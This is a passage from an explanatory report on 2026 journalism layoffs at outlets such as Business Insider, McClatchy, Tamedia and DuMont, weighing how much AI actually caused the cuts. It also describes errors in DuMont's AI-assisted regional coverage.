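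Large cuts continued in the first half of 2026. The *Washington Post* proposed to cut a third of its staff, and the BBC planned to cut about 2,000 jobs, around one in ten, though not all of them in journalism. The Associated Press reduced its editorial staff by 60. Some employers gave reasons unrelated to automation. CBS News closed its radio news service as part of a cut of about 66 jobs, and the financial company Robinhood cut journalists at Sherwood News to focus on newsletters and its app.

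A list of layoffs also leaves out new jobs. The magazine publisher Future, for example, proposed to cut 45 editorial jobs at its technology titles while creating 15 new roles, a net loss of 30.

### Cuts where AI's role is indirect or disputed

AI seems to have drawn readers away from *Business Insider* rather than taken over its journalists' work. In December 2026, the publisher announced its third round of layoffs that year, which would cut about a quarter of its staff (Katz, 2026, *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*). *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the cuts to AI answers that reduce the publisher's search traffic.

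Business Insider plans to organise its coverage around individual journalists, presumably because readers who follow a particular writer are less likely to settle for a chatbot's summary. But its Singapore bureau chief said the cuts there included reporters who had won awards and attracted many readers (Lim, 2026, *Business Insider to cut nearly half of staff in Singapore*).

The newspaper chain McClatchy is harder to classify. In September 2026, it cut up to 30 percent of the staff at some of its papers, months after a controversial push to use AI (Patton, 2026, *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*). In Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future*, a reporter at the chain's *Sacramento Bee* says, "AI is clearly part of the plan moving forward." That is an employee's interpretation, and the timing alone can't show that AI made the cuts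 possible.

Some of the people McClatchy dismissed did work that AI can't easily replace. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. In Tacoma, the company cut the reporter who covered city hall and schools, and a paper in southeast Washington lost its only Spanish-speaking reporter. A company can publish less local reporting and more AI content without believing that one is a good substitute for the other.

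An agreement with the unions barred the Swiss publisher Tamedia from dismissing staff on economic grounds until 30 September 2026. Five days after it expired, the company announced that it would cut 34 full-time posts, affecting 41 people, according to WOZ's *Massenentlassung bei Tamedia* (2026). *Schweizer Medienkonzern Tamedia entlässt Journalisten und setzt immer mehr auf KI* (Bueb, 2026) describes criticism of the company for dismissing journalists while relying more and more on AI. Some of these cuts might have happened earlier without the agreement, so their timing is weak evidence of how much recent AI tools contributed.

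A change of owner can also lead to job cuts. The *Telegraph* announced a restructuring with job losses in October 2026, shortly after the German publisher Axel Springer took it over. n-tv's *Global und KI* (2026) mentions AI in its headline, but new owners often reorganise a newspaper regardless of AI.

Employers' statements about AI's role in job cuts can conflict. In June 2023, Axel Springer told staff at its tabloid *Bild* that AI would replace a range of editorial jobs, according to DW's *AI: Chatbots replace journalists* (2023). A *Bild* spokesperson then said the job losses from the restructuring had "nothing to do with the use of AI", as Citizen Digital's *Germany’s biggest newspaper is cutting 20% of jobs* reports. A company may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors or play it down to avoid a backlash. Politano adds that media companies have another reason to stay silent, because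 admitting that AI made something could weaken their copyright in it.

### A German publisher that reorganised around AI

The closest to a documented case of AI replacing local journalists is at the Cologne publisher DuMont. In August 2026, it announced that the subsidiary producing its newspapers' regional pages would close at the end of September, affecting 57 full-time posts. *Umbau bei Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger Medien trifft 57 Vollzeitstellen* (Knauth, 2026) reports that new digital teams would produce the regional coverage, with AI automating some of the steps. The company's reasons included new technology and years of falling circulation. Its editor-in-chief, Gerald Selch, said the company was automating production steps, not journalism.

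The closure eliminated the jobs of 63 local editors and 12 secretaries, according to *Ein unwürdiges Ende* (Blümel, 2026), an article in a journalists' union magazine. They could apply to join the new teams, but these had only 30 full-time posts, on worse terms.

If DuMont fills all 30 posts, the regional operation will have 27 fewer full-time posts than before, a reduction of 47 percent. AI has probably replaced at most 27 posts there so far, since falling circulation would have put pressure on the budget even without new software. That number doesn't measure the full harm to the staff, because even those who are rehired may earn less.

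The new system has led to serious errors. *„Mogelpackung“* (Schneider, 2026), an article on the media criticism site Übermedien, describes how "Digital Content Specialists" now use AI to gather regional topics and texts. In early October, one of the papers reported on a local school's educational programme with horses. The photograph showed five chickens, and almost all the relevant facts were wrong. One article can't establish how often the new teams make such mistakes, but a reporter who had visited the school would probably have noticed these.
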